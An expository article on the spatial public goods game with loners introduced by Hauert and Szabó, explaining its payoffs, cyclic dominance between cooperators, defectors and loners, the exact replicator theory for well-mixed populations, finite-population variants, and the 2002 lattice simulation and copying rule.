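# The spatial public goods game with loners: the Hauert–Szabó model and its main variants

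## The public goods game, the option to stay out, and the lattice

The spatial public goods game with loners is a mathematical model of cooperation in groups. It comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviours spread through a population when individuals copy others who do better. Players occupy a grid and interact only with their neighbours. Each follows one of three strategies. Cooperators contribute to a common pool, defectors share in the pool without contributing, and loners stay out and receive a small fixed payoff. Christoph Hauert, then at the University of Vienna, and György Szabó, a physicist in Budapest, published the first detailed study of the grid version in 2002. In their simulations, the three strategies keep displacing one another across the grid, and cooperators survive at rates of return on the pool that would be too low for them to survive if everyone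 had to take part.

### Why free riding pays

In a laboratory public goods game, an experimenter multiplies the money players put into a pool and splits the result equally among all participants, whether they paid in or not. *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games* (Szabó and Hauert, 2002) gives the example of four players with $10 each and a pool that the experimenter doubles. If all four put in everything, the pool grows from $40 to $80 and each gets $20. If one keeps the $10, the other three's $30 becomes $60, or $15 each, so the free rider ends with $25 and the contributors with $15. Each dollar paid in returns only 50 cents to the payer, whatever the others do. Players who care only about their own money therefore contribute nothing, and all four finish with their original $10.

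The experimenter multiplies the pool by the multiplication factor, r, here equal to 2. In a group of S participants, a contributor gets back r/S of each unit paid in, so keeping the unit gains 1 − r/S, which is positive whenever r is smaller than S. If r is above 1, though, a group in which everyone pays does better than one in which nobody does. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, therefore require 1 < r < N, where the group size N is the number of players invited to one game.

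With two players, a fixed contribution of one unit and r between 1 and 2, the game is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-person model of the same conflict. A defector who meets a cooperator earns r/2, two cooperators earn r − 1 each, two defectors earn nothing, and a cooperator who meets a defector loses 1 − r/2.

Real players are less calculating than this, at least at first. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) point out in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* that many players invest substantially, but that contributions fall to zero when the same game goes on for several rounds. They note that fining free riders works well, but players have to know who the free riders are. Retaliating by withholding one's own contribution works badly in a group because it hurts cooperators along with defectors. They wanted a mechanism for players who have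 no memory, never meet again and cannot tell who defected, so they proposed letting players stay out of the game.

### The loner

Set the cost of contributing to 1. Among the N invited players, let n_c be the number of cooperators and n_d the number of defectors. The payoffs are then:

- for a cooperator, r·n_c/(n_c + n_d) − 1
- for a defector, r·n_c/(n_c + n_d)
- for a loner, σ

The denominator counts only the players who join, so each loner in the group makes the game smaller. Most of what is interesting about the model comes from this. The game is called compulsory when it has only cooperators and defectors, and voluntary when loners are added.

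The loner's income σ has to lie between 0, which each player earns in a group of defectors, and r − 1, which each player earns in a group of cooperators of any size. Staying out is then better than joining a group where nobody contributes, but worse than joining one where everybody does. With a larger σ nobody would have a reason to join, and with a negative σ nobody would have a reason to stay out.

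By convention, a player who joins the game but finds no other participants earns σ, like a loner. Without this rule, the formula would give a solitary cooperator r − 1, and cooperators among loners would succeed without anyone to cooperate with.

Take r = 3, N = 5 and σ = 1. If all five join, a player who switches from cooperation to defection saves the contribution of 1 and loses the 3/5 it would have returned to them, a net gain of 2/5. If three of the five are loners, only two players remain, and the same switch saves 1 but loses 3/2, a net loss of 1/2. In a group of three, the switch makes no difference. Contributing is therefore the better choice for a selfish player when the group is smaller than the multiplication factor r.

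The strategies can now displace one another in a circle, as in the game of rock, scissors and paper:

- Where nearly everyone cooperates, groups are large. Five cooperators earn 2 each, and one who switches to defection earns 2.4. Defectors spread.
- Where nearly everyone defects, the pool is empty and participants earn close to 0. A loner earns 1. Loners spread.
- Where nearly everyone stays out, the few games that take place are mostly between two players. Two cooperators who meet earn 2 each, twice the loner's income, and cooperators who meet nobody lose nothing by having tried. Cooperators spread, the groups grow, and defection pays again.

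This is cyclic dominance, and its least obvious step is the return from loners to cooperators. That step seems to contradict the payoff formulas, which give a defector exactly 1 more than a cooperator in any one group, whether a pair or a group of five. Cooperators can still earn more on average. Suppose that players meet in random pairs, half of them cooperators and half defectors. A cooperator earns 2 with another cooperator and 0.5 with a defector, on average 1.25. A defector earns 1.5 with a cooperator and 0 with another defector, on average 0.75. Defectors earn more in every mixed pair but less overall, because each cooperator's own contribution raises the payoff of its group. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison within every group reverses when the groups are pooled.

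Hauert and colleagues illustrate the paradox with two groups of ten and r = 5. In the group with eight cooperators, each cooperator earns 3 and each defector 4; in the group with two cooperators, they earn 0 and 1. But across both groups, cooperators average 2.4 and defectors 1.6. The example favors the mechanism somewhat, because it assumes groups of very unequal composition without explaining how they arose. In the voluntary game, these differences arise by chance because groups are small. Players don't have to seek out cooperators, and they choose their strategies before they know who else is in the group.

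A game needs at least two players, so cooperation can become the better choice in this way only if r exceeds 2. Hauert and colleagues prove this for populations without spatial structure.

### Players on a lattice

In a well-mixed population, groups are drawn at random from all players, and so is the player someone looks at when considering a change of strategy. On a lattice, each player occupies one site of a regular grid, plays with a fixed set of neighbours and copies only from them. Simulations usually join the right edge of the grid to the left and the top to the bottom, so that no player is on a border.

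On a square lattice, the von Neumann neighbourhood consists of the four nearest sites, to the north, east, south and west. With the player in the middle that makes N = 5. The Moore neighbourhood adds the four diagonal sites, so that it covers every square a chess king could reach in one move, and N = 9. Hauert and Szabó (2003), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*, also use a honeycomb lattice with N = 7. The players there are the cells of the honeycomb and each touches six others. (Physicists often use the same name for a lattice whose sites are the corners of the cells, with three neighbours each.)

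Copying works in much the same way throughout this literature. A player chosen to update compares its score with a neighbour's and adopts the neighbour's strategy with a probability that grows with the neighbour's lead. Under some update rules, players never copy a neighbour who earns less, while under others they occasionally do, and a noise parameter K sets how often. Players do not calculate what a new strategy would earn them. Hauert and Szabó (2005) conclude in *Game theory and physics* that, because players copy their neighbours, strategies change only along the borders between areas held by different strategies, and a uniform population stays uniform unless random changes of strategy are added.

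Local play helps cooperators even without loners, because they can form clusters. Suppose again that r = 3, with four neighbours per player, and that each player's score comes only from the game centred on its own site. If a straight border separates a block of cooperators from a block of defectors, a cooperator on the border has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, and earns 3·4/5 − 1 = 1.4. The defector opposite has one cooperating neighbour and earns 0.6, so imitation favours the cooperator. But a single defector inside the block of cooperators earns 2.4 while its neighbours earn 1.4, and it will spread. Whether cooperators survive depends on how often the borders are straight rather than ragged, which depends on r and the update rule.

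If a loner instead of a defector occupies the site across the border, the border cooperator earns the full 2. Hauert and Szabó describe two benefits of loners: they take up places along the edge of a cluster where defectors would otherwise sit, and they reduce the number of participants, sometimes enough to remove the dilemma.

### Where the model came from

Hauert and colleagues find the option to stay out in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* of 1755, where a hunter can join a party after a stag, or leave and catch a hare alone. The model's immediate predecessors in modern game theory studied the prisoner's dilemma. Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, let laboratory subjects choose whether to enter a particular prisoner's dilemma. Total earnings rose, and people who intended to cooperate earned more relative to people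 who intended to defect. Intending cooperators were more willing to play, so they met one another more often, although subjects showed no ability to recognise defectors. In Hauert and colleagues' model, by contrast, cooperators and defectors are equally willing to join.

John Batali and Philip Kitcher came closer to the cycle in 1995. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry summarises their result: players who refuse to engage replace defectors, a cooperative strategy replaces those players, and defectors then replace the cooperators. Their cooperators, however, remember past games and play only with those who have never defected against them. In the later model, a loner refuses every game and a cooperator plays with whoever is there. This assumes much less of the players, which makes the reappearance of the cycle more surprising.

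The lattice came from separate work by Martin Nowak and Robert May, who put unconditional cooperators and defectors on a grid in 1992 and found that the two could persist together in shifting patterns over a range of payoffs. In 1994, they and Sebastian Bonhoeffer allowed sites to go empty, and Szabó and Hauert cite that variant as behaving similarly to their own model. An empty site, like a loner, takes no part in any game.

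Hauert, De Monte, Sigmund and Hofbauer set out the voluntary game for a well-mixed population in their September 2001 report on oscillations. The journal version, *Replicator dynamics for optional public good games*, appeared in 2002. That year the four also published the "Red Queen" paper, which made the general case for voluntary participation and included a first look at lattices. Szabó and Hauert's letter then studied the lattice game in detail, and a companion paper, *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with voluntary participation* (2002), did the same for two-player games. The 2003 paper on different geometries compared group sizes and lattice types.

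### Theory, simulation and experiment

The game has an exact solution for well-mixed populations. It covers every permitted value of r, N and σ, which simulations cannot do, but it assumes an infinitely large population in which nobody has neighbours.

The lattice game is far harder to analyse in this way. If every player takes part in all nine games in its Moore neighbourhood, its next move can depend on the strategies in a seven-by-seven block of sites. With three strategies, Hauert and Szabó count 3^49 transition rules, about 10^23. Most knowledge of the lattice game therefore comes from simulation. A simulation can locate quite precisely the value of r at which a strategy disappears, but only for the chosen income, neighbourhood and update rule. It also needs a large grid, because on a small one a rare strategy can die out by chance at a value of r where it would persist on a larger one.

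The pair approximation, a method between proof and simulation, tracks the strategies of neighbouring pairs and estimates larger patterns from them. It is quick and often gets the trend right. It is weakest where cooperators' survival depends on small clusters, because pairs contain too little information about a cluster's shape. In the two-player game without loners, Hauert and Szabó found that it greatly overstated the range in which cooperators survive.

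None of these methods can establish that people behave like the players in the model, which takes experiments. Hauert (2005), in *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, cites a 2003 experiment by Dirk Semmann, Hans-Jürgen Krambeck and Manfred Milinski as confirming the predicted oscillations. Such an experiment can test whether the cycle occurs in human groups, but it is a much weaker test of the lattice thresholds, which depend on who meets whom and who copies whom. Hauert himself was cautious about applying the model to people. "But humans are complicated beings," he told Minkel (2002), in *The Physics of Loners*, when the lattice results came out.

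## Exact theory for randomly mixed populations

Cyclic dominance exists at every permitted value of r, but cooperators persist in a large well-mixed population only if r exceeds 2. Hauert and colleagues proved this in their 2001 report by calculating each strategy's average payoff and then tracking how the shares of the three strategies change as players copy one another.

### From copying to an equation

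Let x, y and z be the shares of cooperators, defectors and loners, which add up to 1. From time to time, a player compares its payoff with that of someone picked at random from the whole population. If the other player earns more, the first adopts that player's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. If the other earns less, nothing changes. As Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund (2004), in *The Dynamics of Public Goods*, point out, this way of copying leads in a very large population to the replicator equation:

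dx/dt = x(P_C − P̄)

Here P_C is the average payoff of cooperators, and P̄ = xP_C + yP_D + zP_L is the average payoff of the whole population. The equations for y and z have the same form. A strategy spreads when it earns more than the population average, and it spreads faster when its lead is larger and when more players already use it. Because strategies spread only by copying, one that nobody uses never reappears.

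### The defector's advantage

Loners always earn σ, so the work lies in finding the other two payoffs. Take one player who is willing to join. Each of the N − 1 other invited players is a loner with probability z. The chance that exactly S − 1 of them join, for a group of S, is

C(N − 1, S − 1) · (1 − z)^(S−1) · z^(N−S)

where the first factor counts the ways of choosing S − 1 players from N − 1. With probability z^(N−1) nobody else joins, and the player earns σ.

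Write f = x/(x + y) for the share of cooperators among those willing to join. A defector in a group of S can expect f(S − 1) cooperators among its co-players, and so earns r·f·(S − 1)/S on average. Averaging over all group sizes gives

P_D = σz^(N−1) + r·f·[1 − (1 − z^N)/(N(1 − z))]

The fraction inside the square brackets is the average of 1/S. It has this compact form because C(N − 1, S − 1)/S equals C(N, S)/N, which turns the sum into a binomial series.

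The cooperator's payoff doesn't need a second calculation, because switching from cooperation to defection in a group of S gains 1 − r/S. The defectors' average lead is therefore the average of this gain over all groups of two or more:

F(z) = P_D − P_C = 1 + (r − 1)z^(N−1) − (r/N)(1 − z^N)/(1 − z)

The middle term corrects for players who find no partner and earn σ either way.

Neither f nor σ appears in F, so whether cooperation or defection yields the higher payoff depends only on how many players stay out, not on how many of the rest cooperate or on what a loner earns.

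Hauert explains the return of cooperation by saying that the typical group has become smaller than r. In the formula, F is zero when the average of 1/S over the games a participant actually plays equals 1/r, so the "typical" size to compare with r is the harmonic mean of the group sizes. The harmonic mean gives small groups extra weight, so cooperation can break even while the ordinary average is still slightly above r.

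### Why r must exceed 2

Every game has at least two participants, so if r is 2 or less, 1 − r/S is never negative and F is positive for every z below 1. Defectors then earn more than cooperators on average, however many players stay out.

If r is above 2, F changes sign, so it is zero at some intermediate fraction of loners. With no loners, F equals 1 − r/N, which is positive. When almost everyone is a loner, nearly all games are between two players, and F is close to (N − 1)(1 − r/2)(1 − z), which is negative.

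To show that this happens only once, Hauert and colleagues use the product (1 − z)F(z), which has the same zeros as F(z) between 0 and 1. Its second derivative changes sign only once, so the curve bends upward at first and downward later. At z = 1 the curve is level and touches zero, so the whole downward-bending part lies below zero. The crossing must therefore be in the upward-bending part, where the curve can pass from positive to negative only once. Defectors earn more than cooperators below the crossing point z*, and cooperators earn more above it.

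For N = 5 and r = 3, the formula becomes

F(z) = 0.4 − 0.6z − 0.6z² − 0.6z³ + 1.4z⁴

Dividing out the root at z = 1 leaves 7z³ + 4z² + z = 2, which gives z* ≈ 0.461. With 46% loners, a participant finds no partner about 5% of the time. It plays in a pair 21% of the time, in a group of three 37%, in a group of four 29% and in a group of five 8%. Cooperating instead of defecting raises its payoff by 1/2 in a pair, makes no difference in a group of three, and lowers its payoff by 1/4 in a group of four and 2/5 in a group of five. When weighted by how often each group size occurs, the gain and the total loss are both about 0.106. The ordinary average group size at this point is 3.26, slightly above r.

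### Simpson's paradox in random groups

With more loners than this, cooperators earn more on average than defectors, even though defectors earn exactly 1 more than cooperators in the same game. For example, with the same N and r and σ = 1, if 70% of the population are loners and the rest are split equally between cooperators and defectors, cooperators average 1.09, defectors 0.91 and loners 1.

Hauert and colleagues illustrated the paradox with two groups of ten, but it would not persist in groups of that size if they were drawn at random. With r = 5 and ten participants in every group, a player who switches to defection always gains 1 − 5/10 = 0.5, so defectors would earn 0.5 more than cooperators on average over many random draws. In the voluntary game, enough groups are smaller than r for cooperators to earn more on average, even when groups are drawn at random.

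### Bursts and closed orbits

F gives only half of the motion, the contest between cooperators and defectors. The other half is whether players join at all. Each cooperator in a game pays 1 and adds r to what the participants share, so the participants together gain r − 1 per cooperator, or f(r − 1) each on average. Joining beats staying out when this exceeds σ. It therefore helps to follow f and z instead of x, y and z:

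- df/dt = −f(1 − f)F(z)
- dz/dt = [σ − f(r − 1)] · z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1))

The direction in which f moves depends only on z, and the direction in which z moves depends only on f.

For r up to 2, F is positive, so f can only fall. If a population of loners contains a few participants, most of them cooperators, participation grows for a while. With N = 5, r = 1.8 and σ = 0.5, it grows as long as cooperators make up more than 62.5% of participants. Their share keeps shrinking, and once it drops below that level, players leave again until almost nobody takes part. Every path therefore leads back to the all-loner state, but a tiny random disturbance that adds mostly cooperators can set off another burst of participation and carry the population far from that state before it returns.

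A mixed equilibrium exists for r above 2, at z = z* and f = σ/(r − 1). With N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, f is 1/2, so the 54% who participate split equally into about 27% cooperators and 27% defectors. At these shares all three strategies earn 1.

If the population starts elsewhere, with few loners and mostly cooperators among the participants, participants earn more than loners. The loner fraction z therefore falls further, while defectors increase relative to cooperators. When f, the fraction of participants who cooperate, drops below 1/2, loners earn more than participants and become more common. Once loners exceed 46% of the population, cooperators earn more than defectors and f rises. When f exceeds 1/2 again, loners rejoin the game and the population returns to its starting state.

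That it returns to exactly the same point takes a further argument. Hauert and colleagues found a quantity that stays constant along every path:

H = σ ln f + (r − 1 − σ) ln(1 − f) + A(z)

where A(z) is a function with slope F(z)/[z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1))]. As the population moves, the change in the terms containing f exactly cancels the change in A. H has a single peak, at the mixed equilibrium, and falls without limit towards the edges, where one of the strategies is absent. The population must stay at its initial height on this hill, and the contour lines of a hill with one peak are closed loops.

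Physicists call such a system Hamiltonian. A frictionless pendulum, for example, keeps swinging to the height from which it was released. The size of the population's oscillations likewise depends on its starting state, and a small disturbance moves the population to a neighbouring loop, where it stays.

### What moves the equilibrium

The mixed equilibrium responds to r in a way that few people would guess. Here are the shares for N = 5 and σ = 1:

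| r | Loners | Cooperators | Defectors | Cooperators among participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 66% | 23% | 11% | 67% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% | 27% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 32% | 27% | 41% | 40% |
| 4 | 20% | 27% | 53% | 33% |
| 4.5 | 10% | 26% | 64% | 29% |

Raising the multiplication factor r lowers f, the share of cooperators among participants. At equilibrium, participants must earn the same as loners, so f(r − 1) has to equal σ. When each contribution returns more, a smaller share of cooperators is enough to bring participants' payoff up to σ. If the share were larger, more players would join, and the larger groups would favour defection. Hauert and colleagues conclude that raising r "favours defection". This is true among participants, but cooperators' share of the whole population rises at first and then hardly changes, and the main effect of a higher r is to replace loners with defectors.

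Raising the loner's income σ has the opposite effect. Since σ does not enter F, the share of loners stays at z* even though loners earn more, and cooperators replace some defectors. If σ rises from 1 to 1.5 with r = 3, loners remain at 46%, cooperators rise from 27% to 40% and defectors fall to 13%.

Inviting larger groups increases the share of loners but does not change the ratio of cooperators to defectors. More players have to decline before the groups are small enough for cooperators to earn as much as defectors. With N = 10 instead of 5, and again r = 3 and σ = 1, about 76% of players are loners, 12% are cooperators and 12% are defectors.

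These results hold only below r = N. At r = N, F is zero even without loners, so a player in a full group loses nothing by cooperating. Random drift can move the population back and forth between cooperators and defectors, but whenever a few loners appear, they vanish again and leave more cooperators than before.

### Why nobody beats the loners

Over a full orbit, all three strategies earn σ on average. Dividing the replicator equation by x shows that the growth rate of the cooperators' share equals P_C − P̄. Since x returns to its initial value after a full orbit, this growth rate averages zero, so P_C and P̄ have the same average. The same holds for the payoffs of defectors and loners. Loners always earn σ, so P̄ averages σ, and so do the payoffs of cooperators and defectors.

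These are time averages, with each moment counted equally. Cooperators earn well above σ during part of the cycle, and if everyone cooperated permanently, each would earn r − 1. The population never keeps that gain, because high returns attract more participants and larger groups favor defectors. Voluntary participation prevents the population from getting stuck at the zero payoff of a compulsory game full of defectors, but the long-run average payoff is no higher than it would be without the public good.

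In the "Red Queen" paper, Hauert and colleagues write that each strategy's average frequency over time equals its equilibrium value, but their longer analysis supports this only for the ratio of cooperators to defectors. The average share of loners depends on the starting point, and in their numerical calculations it exceeds z* on wide orbits. A wide orbit passes close to the all-loner state once per cycle, and the population changes very slowly there because few games take place. A population that starts far from equilibrium therefore has fewer cooperators on average than the 27% in the example.

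### How fragile the orbits are

Hauert and colleagues call the persistence of cooperation "extremely robust" in the "Red Queen" paper and the dynamics "highly degenerate" in the 2001 report. Both descriptions fit because the cyclic advantage that brings cooperators back survives many changes to the model, while the closed orbits depend on an exact cancellation that nearly any change can upset.

One such change is to have players switch to whatever strategy would currently pay best, a rule called best reply. The oscillations then die down and the population settles at the mixed equilibrium, except that, as Hauert and colleagues note, a population that starts close to all defectors first moves to all loners and stays there until a random shock. Best reply also assumes that players know the composition of the population, which is much more than they need to know for copying. If players instead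 copy anyone who earns more, however small the difference, the orbits in the example with r = 3 remain closed, but for other parameter values the equilibrium can attract or repel.

Real populations are finite, so chance can move them off a neutral orbit, and nothing pushes them back. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, calculated the effect for ordinary rock-paper-scissors, which also has closed orbits when wins and losses are equal. Chance drives a finite population outward on average, at a rate inversely proportional to the square of the population size. Eventually a strategy disappears, and under pure copying it cannot come back. The "Red Queen" paper reported stable cycles over a million interactions in early simulations with 5,000 players who copied anyone better off. But the drift would be hard to notice in so large a population, and the simulations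 used a different copying rule from the one behind the replicator equation.

In *Oscillatory dynamics in evolutionary games are suppressed by heterogeneous adaptation rates*, Masuda (2008) simulated 200 players using proportional imitation in the standard case of N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1. The oscillations grew until two of the three strategies died out, usually leaving only loners.

Masuda then let players differ in how readily they copied. With individual rates spread up to 40% either side of the average, the oscillations typically lasted longer, and with a spread of 80% they became more stable. A plausible reason is that slow players still hold the previous strategy when fast ones have moved on, so the population doesn't switch all at once. Masuda proved that in a symmetric rock-paper-scissors game with two copying speeds, any difference in speed turns the neutral equilibrium into a stable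 one. For the game with loners, the only evidence is from simulation. Varying the copying rates failed in several other cyclic games, which Masuda explains by their orbits passing so close to the extinction of one strategy that random fluctuations remove it.

### When lost strategies can return

A small rate of random strategy changes, which biologists call mutation, prevents permanent extinction. If mutations are very rare, the population nearly always consists of a single strategy, and one mutant either takes over or vanishes before the next appears. Traulsen and Hauert worked out the case in which players always copy someone who earns more:

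- Among cooperators, half of all mutants are defectors, and these always take over. Loners fail.
- Among defectors, half of all mutants are loners, and these always take over. Cooperators fail.
- Among loners, a single cooperator has nobody to play with and earns σ like everyone else, so it is as likely to disappear as to be copied. Once there are two, they take over. Defectors fail.

The population is half as likely to leave the loner state as it is to leave either the cooperator or the defector state, so it spends 50% of its time in the loner state and 25% in each of the others. In the compulsory game, it would spend almost all of its time in the defector state.

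These percentages do not depend on r, N or σ, provided that r is below N and σ lies between 0 and r − 1, so r need not exceed 2. Cooperators who replace loners under these conditions meet no defectors, and when two of them play together, each earns r − 1, which is more than σ. The threshold in the replicator analysis arises because all three strategies are present at once. Lasting coexistence requires r to exceed this threshold, but a population can still pass through periods of cooperation below it.

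A different copying rule gives different percentages. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, used a Moran process, in which players are more likely to copy those with higher payoffs, but less successful players are sometimes copied too. For 100 players and the standard N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, the population spent 48% of the time with loners, 39% with cooperators and 13% with defectors. Defectors were rare because they were the easiest to replace. A single loner took over a population of defectors with probability 0.25, while a single defector took over cooperators with probability 0.08 and a single cooperator took over loners with probability 0.07. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) notes that outcomes in finite populations generally depend on the update rule, on who interacts with whom, and on whether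 lost strategies can return.

### Returns and group size in simulation

*Interplay of Reward and Size of Groups* (Stock, Valverde and colleagues, 2024) reports the most extensive simulations of the well-mixed game. Two randomly chosen players each play in a separate random group, then one copies the other with a probability that rises smoothly with how much more the other earned. A noise parameter sets how often players copy someone who earned less. There is no mutation, and σ is always 1.

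With 10,000 players, groups of five and little noise, the three strategies coexisted almost steadily at r = 2.5 but went through large cycles at r = 3.5. With ten times as much noise, three runs at r = 3.5 cycled for a while and then ended with defectors only. Masuda's population ended with loners instead, but at a different r and under a different rule.

Part of the difference from the exact theory comes from the copying rule. In Stock and colleagues' model, players compare their payoffs from a single game. This would make no difference on average under proportional imitation, because lucky and unlucky draws cancel, but an S-shaped rule prevents them from cancelling, so even an infinite population would not follow the replicator equation exactly.

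Larger populations cycled for longer. With groups of eight, the longest runs lasted about ten times as long with 4,096 players as with 1,024 and completed about three times as many cycles, but all of them still ended with one strategy. Strategies disappeared sooner when groups were larger. With groups of four and r near 2.5, almost half the runs had not settled after 100,000 rounds of updating.

Across all the group sizes, runs ended with loners when r was 2 or less and with cooperators when r was at least the group size. Between these limits, any of the three strategies could win. The upper limit agrees with the theory, since F is no longer positive in a full group once r reaches N. The lower limit is consistent with the r > 2 condition but is a weak test of it. With σ = 1, a group of cooperators earns more than loners only if r − 1 exceeds 1, so nobody has a reason to join when r is below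 2. A simulation with σ = 0.5 and r = 1.8 would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Copying only within one's own group

Random mixing assumes that players can meet anyone and copy anyone. In *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation*, Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen (2025) keep only the first assumption. They divide an infinitely large population into two communities whose members play the public goods game together but copy only people from their own community.

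Both communities then face the same payoffs, and F is unchanged. The ratio of cooperators to defectors changes at the same rate in each community, so if it starts twice as high in one as in the other, it stays twice as high. The same is true of the ratio of cooperators to loners. The long-run outcome depends on these fixed differences between the communities. For some starting mixtures, both communities spiral into a steady state. For others, they swing ever closer to the edges, with one strategy after another nearly vanishing. Closed orbits remain only on the borderline between these outcomes, which includes the case where the communities start identical and the model reduces to the original one.

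Bousseyroux and colleagues illustrate this with two communities, one of which holds 70% of the population, using invited groups of seven, r = 4 and σ = 1. When one community started with 20% cooperators, 14% defectors and 66% loners, and the other with 55%, 10% and 35%, the strategy shares settled down. When the communities started with 30%, 40% and 30%, and with 10%, 80% and 10%, the oscillations grew. Convergence generally fails if nearly everyone in one community starts with the same strategy, because the imbalance never goes away.

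"Stabilize" in their title means that the shares stop moving, not that cooperation becomes more common. The steady state still has to satisfy F(z) = 0 and f = σ/(r − 1) for the population as a whole, which in this example gives about 44% loners, 19% cooperators and 37% defectors. Bousseyroux and colleagues make the same point. But a population can now stay near these values instead of circling them, which could matter a good deal for a finite population, where wide swings end in extinction.

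### What random mixing leaves out

Even in this version, everyone plays with everyone, so the shares of the three strategies are enough to describe the population. They are not enough on a lattice, where two populations with 46% loners, 27% cooperators and 27% defectors can develop quite differently if cooperators are clustered in one and scattered in the other. F(z) applies when each co-player is a loner with the same probability z, but a player with fixed neighbours may have four loners around it or none, and those neighbours will probably have much the same strategies in the next round.

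The theory therefore cannot predict how much loners help cooperators beyond what clustering already does. In a well-mixed compulsory game, cooperators die out at every r below N, so any cooperation in the voluntary game is due to loners, whereas on a lattice some of it would exist without them. The theory also has no threshold at which loners go extinct, because below r = N a well-mixed population without loners fills up with defectors, and staying out then gives the higher payoff again. On a lattice, if clusters of cooperators can hold off defectors by themselves, loners may be unable to return. The equal-payoff result does not carry over to the lattice either, because it requires players to choose whom to copy from among the entire population.

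Even the threshold r = 2 may not hold on a lattice. The "Red Queen" paper reports that cooperators on a lattice persist whenever r exceeds σ + 1, the condition under which full cooperation gives a higher payoff than staying out. All the lattice simulations it presents use σ = 1, which makes both thresholds 2. For smaller σ, the lattice threshold falls below 2, so cooperators with fixed neighbours could persist at values of r where a well-mixed population returns to loners.

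## The 2002 lattice simulation

Szabó and Hauert simulated the lattice game with groups of five and a loner's income of 1. Cooperators needed r above 4.526 to survive without loners, but only above 2 with them. Both thresholds come from a single set of parameters.

### The algorithm

The lattice is a square of M by M sites with wrapped edges. M lies between 400 and 2,000, so there are between 160,000 and 4 million players, each with four neighbours. The simulation runs as follows:

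1. Give every site one of the three strategies at random.
2. Pick a player x at random, then pick y at random from x's four neighbours.
3. Calculate the score P(x) from one game between x and its four neighbours, and P(y) from one game between y and its four neighbours. A cooperator or defector with no other participants scores σ.
4. Let x adopt y's strategy with the probability given below.
5. Go back to step 2.

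Players update one at a time, so each change can affect the next comparison. Scores depend only on the current strategies, and nobody accumulates wealth or remembers past games. One Monte Carlo step consists of M² rounds of steps 2 to 4, which gives each player an average of one chance to change strategy. Szabó and Hauert let the strategy shares settle before averaging them but give no fixed running time. For the two-player version, Hauert and Szabó later averaged over 10,000 to a million Monte Carlo steps.

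In step 3, Szabó and Hauert score each player only in the group centred on its own site. Each player also belongs to four other groups, one centred on each neighbour, and a strict version of the game would add up its scores from all five. They use one group because it is faster, and they report that this changes the dynamics only slightly. The scores of x and y depend on the strategies at eight sites if each plays one game and at 18 sites if each plays five, which raises the number of possible arrangements from 6,561 to about 387 million.

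Because of the shortcut, x and y also compare scores from different games. Each belongs to the other's group, but the other three players in each group are different. A cooperator can therefore outscore a neighboring defector if enough of its other neighbors cooperate.

### The copying rule

The probability that x adopts y's strategy is

W = 1 / (1 + exp[(P(x) − P(y) + τ)/K])

Here K is the noise and τ is the cost of switching. Szabó and Hauert set both to 0.1. If K were zero, x would copy y if and only if y's lead exceeded τ. With a very large K, x would copy y about half the time, regardless of their scores. Hauert and Szabó interpret the noise as variation in payoffs or mistakes in decisions.

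Despite its name, nobody pays the cost of switching. It enters only the comparison, where it acts as a handicap on the neighbour's strategy. The table gives the copying probabilities with and without it, for K = 0.1:

| Neighbour's lead | W with τ = 0.1 | W with τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| −0.25 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

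For example, suppose r = 3 and x is a defector whose neighbours are one cooperator, two defectors and one loner. Four players participate, the cooperator's contribution grows to 3, and each participant receives 0.75. If y is the loner, who earns 1, the exponent is (0.75 − 1 + 0.1)/0.1 = −1.5, so x becomes a loner with probability W of about 0.82. If the loner were updating instead and picked the defector, the exponent would be 3.5 and the loner would become a defector with probability of about 0.03.

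The loner's strategy is therefore about 28 times as likely to replace the defector's as the reverse. Without τ, the ratio would be only 12. The cost of switching makes all changes rarer, but it reduces changes for the worse proportionally more than changes for the better.

A reluctance to switch can favour cooperation or defection even though it applies to everyone. Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection*, found that it raises the r that cooperation needs in a compulsory game where payoffs have only a slight influence and players choose among all their neighbours at once. In their formula, a rare cooperator does well if it earns more than a weighted average of its neighbours and the players two steps away, and reluctance shifts the weight towards the neighbours. Neighbours share in the cooperator's contributions, so they are harder to out-earn.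 The 2002 rule compares x with only one neighbour, so this shift can't happen there. Still, the result is a reason to read narrowly Szabó and Hauert's statement that changing σ, K and τ "within realistic limits" leaves the dynamics qualitatively the same. The thresholds can move even if the same regimes appear in the same order.

### Why clustering alone is weak protection

At the compulsory threshold of 4.526, each unit a player contributes returns 4.526/5, or about 0.905, to that player, so a cooperator loses less than a tenth of a unit by contributing. Clustering therefore sustains cooperators in this simulation only when the dilemma has nearly disappeared. Just above the threshold, Szabó and Hauert saw isolated colonies of cooperators that wandered, merged and split. Below it, defectors eventually filled the lattice.

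This happens because borders don't stay straight. On a straight border at r = 3, cooperators outscore the defectors opposite by 1.4 to 0.6, and a cooperator copies the defector opposite with a probability of only about one in 8,000 per comparison. Suppose that one defector on the border copies the cooperator opposite. The new cooperator has three defecting neighbours and earns 0.2, so it will probably switch back soon. Until it does, the defectors on either side of it earn 1.2, and the cooperators opposite them copy them with a probability of about 5% per comparison.

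A defector that sticks out into the cooperators' territory has three cooperating neighbours and earns 1.8, while the cooperators on either side of it drop to 0.8. They copy the defector almost every time they compare payoffs with it, which widens the gap in the border. Irregularities in the border therefore tend to grow when defectors make them and close when cooperators do.

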